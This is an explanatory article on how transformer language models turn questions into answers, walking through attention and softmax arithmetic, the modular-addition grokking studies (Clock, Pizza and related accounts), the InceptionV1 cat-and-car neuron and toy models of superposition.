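# How neural networks turn questions into answers: what is known of the mechanism, what is not, and what counts as understanding

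## How a language model computes an answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights determine how the function turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind, which answer questions by making this estimate over and over.

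Engineers can write down every multiplication and addition a language model performs to produce an answer. They mostly cannot say what procedure that arithmetic follows when the answer is correct, or predict which questions the model will get wrong. Interpretability is the field that works on this problem, and one branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the procedure from the model's weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

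"Understanding" here means people's understanding of the system. Whether the system itself understands anything is a separate question, which philosophers have debated at least since John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment of 1980.

### From text to vectors

A language model given the text "What is the capital of Peru? Answer:" should continue it with "Lima". First, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. Thomas (2025), in *The maths you need to start understanding LLMs*, gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose list has 50,257 entries, in which "The" is number 464. The Peru text has about nine tokens, counting the question mark and the colon as one each.

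The model then looks up each token's number in a table to get the token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. This list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and can have tens of thousands in large models. Most designs also encode each token's position in the text, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens.

From here on the model works with nine vectors side by side, one per token position. It passes them through a stack of layers whose design, the transformer, goes back to Vaswani and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 such layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between positions, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it works on. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) writes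 the rule for one position as a plain sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so whatever an early layer contributes stays available to every later layer unless a component cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear out earlier contributions this way.

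### One attention step, in numbers

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position, compared with the keys at others, settles how much weight each of those positions gets. The values are the content that the head then copies. Vaswani and colleagues gave the formula for all positions at once:

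Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of similar length, it is larger when they point in more similar directions. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

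Here is the step for the colon, the last position in the example, using invented vectors and only three earlier positions. The query at the colon is (2, 0, 2, 0). Each key has four entries, so √dₖ is 2.

| Position | Key (invented) | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | (2, 0) |
| Peru | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.84 | (0, 3) |
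| ? | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (1, 1) |

The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives about (0.27, 2.57), nearly all of it from "Peru". A fourth weight matrix expands this sum back to the full length of the residual stream, and the model adds it to the vector at the colon, which now contains information about Peru.

A real head does the same with keys of 64 or 128 entries, and many heads run in parallel in every layer. In a language model of this type, no position can draw on later ones. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently around zero with variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so its typical size grows as √dₖ. Without the division, vectors with many entries would produce scores so large that softmax would give almost all the weight to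 one position, and the gradients used in training would be very small.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head's query and key matrices alone determine where it copies from, while its value and output matrices alone determine what it copies and in what form. Researchers can therefore study the two pairs separately, and much later work on transformers does so.

### The MLP layer and the final scores

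The MLP layer multiplies the vector at a position by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times the vector's length. Each entry in the longer list is the output of one neuron. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (the simplest version turns negative numbers into zero), and a second matrix brings the list back to its original length. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrix multiplications would be equivalent to one. A course text from the University of Illinois describes the design as a linear operator followed by a "detail discard", and says it is called "neural" because it is based on a picture of neurons that leaves out almost everything known about them.

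After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here the colon, by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Thomas works this through for an imaginary vocabulary of three tokens. If the tokens are "Cusco", "Quito" and "Lima", with scores of 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Raising the score for "Lima" from 3 to 5 increases its probability to 0.94. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 11, 12 and 13 would give the same probabilities as 1, 2 and 3.

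The software running the model picks the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. A model that writes pages of reasoning before its answer repeats this loop thousands of times.

With all its layers removed, a language model can use only the current token to predict the next, so the best it can do is a table of which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give "Barack" followed by "Obama" as a typical entry. On the Peru question, such a model would predict whatever most often comes after a colon. They showed that adding one layer of attention heads, with no MLP, adds patterns of the form "A … B C" to this table, in which an earlier "A" and a current "B" make "C" more likely to come next. This model might even produce "Lima", because "capital" could make capital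 cities more likely and "Peru" could make things Peruvian more likely. But these effects are simply added together, and the model needs more layers for its prediction to depend on the two words jointly in more than a very limited way.

### Two meanings of "embedding a question"

A language model turns a question into many vectors, although people often say that it "embeds" the question, as if into one point in space. A nine-token question in a 96-layer model produces nine initial embeddings and nine new vectors after every layer, 873 in all. The model computes the next token directly from only one of these, the vector at the last position after the last layer. Information from other positions has to reach that vector through attention. Elhage and colleagues avoid the word "embedding" for the later vectors because, by the middle of the network, the vector at a position may hold a good deal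 of information about other tokens.

Search systems do compress a whole question into one vector, using an embedding model that is often itself a transformer. The operator has already compressed millions of passages in the same way. The system takes the dot product of the question's vector with each passage's vector and returns the passages with the highest scores. If every vector has length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With invented numbers again, suppose the question's vector is (0.6, 0.8), that of a passage on the founding of Lima is (0.8, 0.6), and that of a passage on llama farming is (1, 0). The cosines are 0.96 and 0.6, so the passage on Lima comes first.

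Such a system finds existing text rather than composing an answer, and it succeeds only if training has placed questions near their answers. What should count as "near" depends on the purpose. Thomas notes that a zoologist might want a space that groups domestic cats with lions and tigers, while a space that puts cats next to dogs would be better for everyday use. Many commercial products combine the two methods by using an embedding search to fetch a few passages and pasting them into the text that a language model then continues.

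### Meaning as direction

A single number in the residual stream need not stand for anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get the same outputs. Rotation leaves the angles between vectors unchanged, so researchers look for meaning in directions.

Early evidence came from word vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that programs computed for each word from large bodies of text. Similar words have nearby vectors, and relations such as country to capital appear as consistent directions, as the teaching page *The LLM Revolution* explains. For example, the direction from "Peru" to "Lima" is roughly the same as the direction from "Kenya" to "Nairobi".

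The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to everything inside a network. It holds that a network represents a property as a direction, and the strength of the property as how far a vector extends along that direction. The vector at "Peru" would then be roughly a sum of different amounts of "country", "South America" and "last word of a question". A later component could measure each amount by taking a dot product with the matching direction. The hypothesis fits many of the properties that researchers have examined, but some quantities lie along curves.

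If the directions for two properties are not perpendicular, the dot product used to measure one is also affected by the other. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If every property needed its own perpendicular direction, a model with d = 4,096, a common width for a mid-sized model, could represent only 4,096 properties, which seems far too few.

Two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two vectors of length one is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In d dimensions, the squares of each vector's entries sum to one, so a typical entry has a size of about 1/√d. The product of two such entries has a size of about 1/d and, for random vectors, a random sign. Most of the d products cancel when added, which leaves a total of about √d × 1/d,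 or 1/√d. For d = 2, this is about 0.7, an angle of 45 degrees. For d = 4,096, it is 1/64, or about 0.016, an angle of about 89 degrees.

A standard bound from probability theory shows that a d-dimensional space contains a set of at least e^(dε²/4) directions in which every pair has a cosine between −ε and ε. For d = 4,096, the bound guarantees about 28,000 directions when ε is 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ when ε is 0.2.

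Spatial intuition doesn't prepare people for high-dimensional geometry. The mathematician Terence Tao gives an example in a podcast interview, Into the Impossible's *LLMs Are Simpler Than You Think*. A circle fills most of the square around it and a ball fills about half of its cube, but a thousand-dimensional ball fills almost none of its thousand-dimensional cube.

If a hundred random directions are active at once in 4,096 dimensions, their combined interference with the reading of any other direction is about √100/64, or 0.16, which is ten times the interference from a single one. Packing many properties into one space therefore works best when only a few are present at a time. The hypothesis that networks store properties this way is called superposition.

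### Where the weights come from

Training sets the entries of all these matrices, which are the model's weights. It starts from random weights and a huge collection of text. At every position in the text, the model assigns some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the minus natural logarithm of that probability is called the loss. If the next token was "Lima", a probability of 0.67 gives a loss of 0.4 and a probability of 0.09 gives a loss of 2.4. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The training program shifts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process on more text, for up to trillions of tokens. Later rounds, on sample conversations and on rewards for good answers, adjust the same weights in much the same way. Engineers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training rule,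 but not the individual weights. The procedure the finished model uses to get from "capital" and "Peru" to "Lima" is a result of training, which can succeed without anyone knowing what that procedure is.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, bases his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* on this fact. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built" and compares the work to growing a plant. The grower chooses the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis, but cannot predict the plant's exact shape.

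### Features, circuits and interventions

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a network computes for a particular input, whereas its weights are the same for every input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a country" or "this text is in French". The network often represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that carry out an identifiable part of the computation. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) treats the network as a graph, with attention heads and neurons as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and defines a circuit as part of that graph.

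Suppose a researcher finds an activation that is large whenever a text mentions Peru. This correlation doesn't show whether later parts of the network use the activation. To find out, she can intervene by changing the activation while the network is running and observing the output. If the model is asked for the capital of Peru, she can set the activation to zero, or to its average over many other texts, and check whether the probability of "Lima" falls. She can also run the model on the same question about Kenya, save the activation, and insert it at the same place in the run about Peru. If the model now produces "Nairobi", the activation carried the identity of the country. A third option is to amplify the activation by adding more of the feature's direction than the input produced. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and Amodei recounts that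 the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Researchers can also learn something by changing only a network's inputs. Tao describes a case from knot theory, the study of tangled loops. A neural network learned to predict one numerical property of a knot, its signature, from about twenty others, and was right roughly 90 per cent of the time. Mathematicians varied the inputs one by one and found that the predictions depended mostly on three of them. This led them to a precise conjecture about knots, which they then proved. The experiment did not show how the network made its predictions, because that requires examining its activations.

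### Three levels of description

People can describe a language model at the level of its arithmetic, its mechanism or its behaviour. By separating these levels, they can say more exactly what they know about the model and what they do not.

Anyone who has the weights can inspect all of the arithmetic, and none of it is advanced. Thomas explains it with school mathematics. *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models* (Breeden, 2026) builds its explanation from first principles in standard mathematical and statistical terms. Tao says that training and running a model requires matrix multiplication and a little calculus, which an undergraduate could easily handle.

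Even in tiny models, though, knowing the arithmetic is not enough to explain it. For a single attention head in a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues derive two tables that fully describe the head. One scores how strongly any token draws on any other, and the other gives the effect of each token on the probability of every possible next token. With GPT-2's vocabulary, each table would have 50,257 × 50,257 exact entries, about 2.5 billion, which is too many for anyone to read.

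A description of the mechanism explains what the arithmetic accomplishes: which features the network computes from the input, which components combine them, and how this produces the answer. Elhage and colleagues could give a good part of such a description for models with at most two layers and only attention heads. They had much less success with MLP layers and said they were still a "very long" way from reverse engineering a large model. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. Tao observes that when people ask an AI system to explain its chain of thought, it often produces nonsense, and even a sensible explanation is more output from the same calculation and may not match how the system reached its answer.

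Behaviour is a model's output and how well it performs on different kinds of task. Anyone can observe it, but it is hard to predict for inputs that no one has tried. This is what puzzles Tao. In the Into the Impossible interview he says that "the mystery is not so much how they run" but why models do very well at some tasks and badly at others, when people lack even rough rules for predicting which. "We can only just make empirical experiments," he says. He attributes this partly to the data. Mathematicians have good theories of pure noise and of rigid patterns, but not of partly structured data such as human language. He compares this to physics, where living cells fall in a gap between the theory of single atoms and the theory of smooth bulk matter.

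The models have improved a great deal, but the complaint still applies. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, still found tools that beat human experts on some problems and claimed on others that all odd numbers are prime. In August 2026 Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, treated the abilities of AI systems in his field as a family of conjectures with blanks for the tasks, the cost, the amount of human help and the reliability. He noted that most of the evidence comes from uncontrolled conditions in which people announce their successes but not their failures. He singled out one exception, First Proof, a project that sets research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. In its second batch, expert referees passed at least one AI solution to seven of the ten problems. People obtained this impressive result by running the test;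 no theory of transformers had predicted how many problems the AI systems would solve, or which ones.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that colleagues often compare the field to physics at the start of the twentieth century, because no one fully understands many of the experimental results and experiments often surprise researchers. The comparison is hopeful, since physicists later found a theory that explained their results.

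Amodei writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it makes a mistake after getting most things right. He calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He softens the claim in a footnote, which lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, such as economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain. But hardly anything on that list is a product that a company designs and sells, so his claim about technology more or less stands. Amodei is not neutral, because his company sells language models and hopes to gain a commercial edge from interpretability. However, researchers without such a stake agree with him that developers cannot read the mechanism off the weights.

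Tao and Amodei are often quoted as if they were saying the same thing, but solving one man's problem might not solve the other's. Researchers could use a statistical law to predict a model's success rate on arithmetic without learning how the model adds. They could also trace every step behind the answer "Lima" without being able to predict how the model would do on a question about tax law.

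## A small network that learned modular addition

Researchers have recovered the mechanism of at least one small transformer in considerable detail. The network's only task was addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock face with hours numbered 0 to 112. A total that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network and used its weights and activations to work out how it adds. Most later work on the problem starts from theirs.

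The network has one layer, made up of four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. Its residual stream has 128 entries, and it has fewer than 230,000 weights. It reads three tokens, a, b and "=", and uses the vector at "=" to compute a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The tokens are arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible pairs of a and b. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of these pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and tested it on the rest.

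### Addition by rotation

The trained network's embedding table places every number on several circles. On a circle of frequency k, moving from one number to the next means turning by k/113 of a full circle. The number a therefore sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network uses five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles. The attention heads and the MLP layer do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

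cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Full turns make no difference to a sine or cosine, so the wrap-around at 113 takes care of itself. The last matrices then compare the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c.

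For 100 + 20 at frequency 14, each step is a turn of 44.6 degrees. Ignoring full turns, 100 is at 140.2 degrees, with coordinates (−0.768, 0.640), and 20 is at 172.0 degrees, with coordinates (−0.990, 0.139). The first identity gives 0.768 × 0.990 − 0.640 × 0.139, or about 0.67. The second gives −0.640 × 0.990 − 0.768 × 0.139, or about −0.74. The point (0.67, −0.74) is at 312.2 degrees, which is the position of 7, because 7 × 44.6 is 312.2.

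One frequency is not enough, however. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees come to 356.8, almost a full turn, so 15 sits right beside 7 on this circle and scores 0.998. The other circles separate them:

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
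| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

If all five waves count equally, the highest-scoring answers after 7 are 23 and 104, with 2.6 each. The real network gives the waves large but somewhat different weights, so softmax assigns the correct answer a probability close to 1. The network's loss on sums outside its training data was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability above 0.9999997 for the correct answer.

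### The evidence for the algorithm

The first clue to how the network worked was that its weights contained wave patterns. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. A list of 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies, and an unstructured embedding table would contain all of them in similar amounts. Nanda and colleagues found only six with substantial strength in the trained table, five of which mattered in later parts of the network. Attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as a and b changed.

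Regular waves could still be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers checked the intermediate steps. The matrix that converts the neurons' activations into scores depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Along each of these directions, the trigonometric formula accounted for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in the activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. A sum of five cosines, each with one fitted weight, explained 95 per cent of the variation in all 1.4 million scores the network can produce.

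They also intervened in the network, replacing or deleting parts of the computation:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

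Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also made the network clearly worse, while removing any other frequency did not. The strongest evidence comes from the rows where the network improved after everything outside the explanation was removed. If the removed part had contained a second method, the network should have got worse. Other researchers have since turned explanations of this kind into mathematical proofs about a network's accuracy.

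It remained unclear how the network multiplies cosines together, as the identities require, when an MLP layer can only form weighted sums and apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain this using a simpler network without attention that adds modulo 23. Each neuron first adds a wave in a to a wave in b. If we call these waves x and y, squaring their sum gives x² + 2xy + y², which contains the product xy, and ReLU's bend at zero has a similar effect. They tested this by replacing ReLU after training. With squaring or the absolute value, the network still got every sum right. With cubing, which produces no xy term, its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, the level of guessing.

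Each neuron's output also contains unwanted waves. He and colleagues found that the peaks of neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted waves mostly cancel when the network adds up the neurons' outputs. They proved that in an idealised version the scores peak at the correct answer, with false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b.

### Grokking

The network's accuracy during training did not reveal that it was building any of this. It soon got all its training sums right but failed on the others, as a network would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this kind of late jump in 2022 and called it grokking. Some researchers suspected that grokking was peculiar to transformers, but others soon found it in different kinds of network, as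 *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts.

A network that already gets every training example right can keep changing because of weight decay, a common addition to the training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This favours solutions that work with small weights, and memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than computing them with a few waves.

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished algorithm to study how the network changed during the flat stretch before accuracy jumped. They saved copies of the network throughout training and computed two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while accuracy does not. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the scores and measured how well the network did. For the excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and measured how well the network did on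 its training sums, which shows how much it relies on memory.

Up to epoch 1,400, the network was memorising, so the excluded loss fell with the ordinary training loss while the restricted loss stayed high. From then until epoch 9,400, performance on both training and unseen sums barely moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network shifted from memory to the waves for the training sums. Nanda and colleagues call this period circuit formation. During the cleanup, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers and the loss on unseen sums dropped steeply. The jump in accuracy therefore came after the network had built the algorithm, when the memorised answers stopped interfering with it.

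Several results support the role of weight decay. With less of it, Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to grok, and without it or a similar pressure they did not grok at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes an account by Varma and colleagues (2023) in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and the generalising one achieves more with weights of the same size. From this account they correctly predicted two new effects, which the review lists as "ungrokking", in which further training on a smaller set of examples makes a network lose its general solution, and "semi-grokking", in which a network's accuracy jumps late in training, but only to a partial level.

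He and colleagues described the memorising stage in more detail. Since a + b equals b + a, a sum can appear in the training set in both orders or in only one. Their network first memorised the sums that appeared in both orders, while its accuracy on those that appeared in only one order fell to zero. It then learned those as well.

Researchers could define the progress measures only because they already had the finished network and knew which five frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen. Their method can show that the network was making progress during the flat stretch, but someone watching a new network train on an unfamiliar task could not have used it to predict the jump. Sudden gains also appear as language models grow, and nobody has a finished algorithm to work back from in those cases.

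Knowing what the network learned also doesn't explain why training produced it. An analysis by He and colleagues showed that the frequencies in each neuron compete as they grow from the random starting weights. The one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights outgrows the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes from the outset that waves are the right description of the weights, and tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

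### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn different methods even for modular addition, so what researchers learn from one network may not apply to others like it. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared ordinary one-layer transformers with versions in which every position gets the same attention. The networks with fixed attention used a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues had described. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the earlier method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

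The Pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4. Their midpoints all lie on the line that runs through 2 and 8. Every total has a line of this kind, so a network can find the answer by working out which narrow slice of the disc contains the midpoint. The resulting score for an answer c is:

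|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which is a weakness of the method. On a clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their totals. A network can compensate by using more circles, on which the same numbers are not opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent.

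On single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores of a fixed-attention network, against 75 per cent for the Clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed attention from fixed to fully learned, the resulting networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. They also found solutions of neither type. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and others arranged the numbers along lines or curves in three dimensions. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across seven studies. Part of the disagreement may come from Zhong and colleagues' very strict test for what counts as a circle.

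McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that the different methods are versions of a single method. They modelled it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets people replace one calculation with several smaller ones. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the number down to 3, 10, 17 and so on. The second narrows it down to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

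The theorem needs a modulus that splits into factors, as 91 splits into 7 × 13, but 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate groups. On the circle of frequency 14, the neighbours of 7 include 112, 15 and 23, and a neuron with that frequency responds to all of them. A neuron with frequency 35 responds to a different neighbourhood of 7. The correct answer is the only number that belongs to every neighbourhood.

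This also explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives at least an even chance that, with four frequencies picked at random, the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. In networks with one to four layers, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically across moduli of very different sizes. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact groups.

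Clock and Pizza can both be versions of an algorithm described this loosely. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways. Their result is therefore compatible with much of what Zhong and colleagues measured.

In a follow-up by largely the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They looked at the inputs to the neurons, one frequency at a time, and found that both networks had the filled disc of midpoints that was supposed to distinguish the Pizza. They then trained 703 networks of each design and found the two kinds of transformer almost indistinguishable by this measure. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, is possible in theory but does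 not arise naturally.

This is strong evidence about the first step of the computation because it comes from the other side's own networks, but it doesn't cover the whole path to the answer. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the network as running the Clock algorithm, and uses it as a well-understood base for experiments on how models carry knowledge from one language to another. In both accounts of the transformers, the numbers start out on circles, the network uses a few frequencies, and the scores peak where c equals a + b. The accounts differ on how the network combines the two numbers between the circles and the scores.

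### Why this network could be solved

The network can face only 12,769 different questions, so researchers could check their explanation against all of them. They also knew the correct answer to each one and could say exactly what any proposed method should produce at every step. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took much manual work. McCracken and colleagues still cannot explain why networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings use every available frequency, while those with trainable embeddings or more layers use only a few.

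Finding the mechanism depended at least as much on knowing the right mathematics as on the network's small size. Fourier analysis was already the standard tool for quantities that repeat in a cycle, so the waves were easy to see once someone applied it. The same kind of transformer, trained to multiply modulo 113 instead of add, seemed much harder to explain, because earlier studies of networks that multiply had found all frequencies in use and no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), a short workshop paper, showed that those studies had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons followed a single frequency. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by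 exponent, leaving the weights unchanged, 496 neurons did, and the embedding table reduced to four frequencies.

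## The cat-and-car neuron and what the units of a network represent

Nguyen knew from number theory what pattern to look for in the multiplying network. Researchers studying a network that recognises photographs or continues text have no theorem from which to work out what pattern to expect, or whether single neurons are the right parts to study. They have argued about this since 2020, and much of the argument goes back to one neuron in an image network.

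The network is InceptionV1, which Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Each of its neurons outputs a number for every patch of the picture, and the number is large when the patch contains something the neuron responds to. Neuron 4e:55 is number 55 in layer 4e, the seventh of the network's nine main blocks. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020). They looked at the photographs that produced its largest outputs and also used feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the neuron's output as large as possible. Both methods turned up cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

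Olah and his co-authors considered whether these things shared some subtle property and decided that they did not, because the artificial images contained whiskers, fur and shiny metal. They called the neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that look unrelated. Such neurons make a computation harder to trace, because when 4e:55 is active and a later neuron draws on it, a researcher can't tell whether that activation represents a cat or a car.

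### The V-shape reading

Cammarata rejected his earlier conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 on the website of Goodfire, the AI start-up where he works. He describes opening a grid of pictures he had seen hundreds of times and asking what one thing they might have in common. Almost at once he saw a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage at length in *I Can See Everything*.

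People can test this reading on things other than cats and cars. Pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also excite the neuron, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. V-shaped flames do too, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Round shapes suppress it. If the neuron were an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car", we would have no reason to expect these responses.

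But a neuron that responds to V shapes may also respond to other things, and a pure V detector would respond without whiskers or shiny metal. Cammarata seems to have accepted part of this point. HeadTopics reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature underlying both. The remaining disagreement with the 2020 paper is about whether the pairing is arbitrary. One could test this by comparing the neuron's response to a plain drawn V with its response to a cat whose face is turned so that no V is visible.

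### Superposition in a toy model

Researchers took 4e:55 seriously because they soon had a theory of why a network might use one neuron for both cats and cars. A high-dimensional space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training can lead a network to use these extra directions. Their smallest network had only two dimensions, so they could draw its features on paper.

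The input x is a list of five numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is either absent, with the value 0, or present with a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the five numbers into two and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W has five columns, one per feature, and each column is an arrow in the plane. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared differences between x and x′, weighting errors on some features more heavily than others.

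When all five features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones as arrows at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon works because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while arrows further apart have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, and the arrows have length one, the product WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Adding a small negative b brings the two entries of 0.31 down to zero, and ReLU turns the negative entries into zero. Because b also lowers the first entry, the arrows have to be about a fifth longer, and b a little more negative to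 match, for the network to recover all five numbers from two without error.

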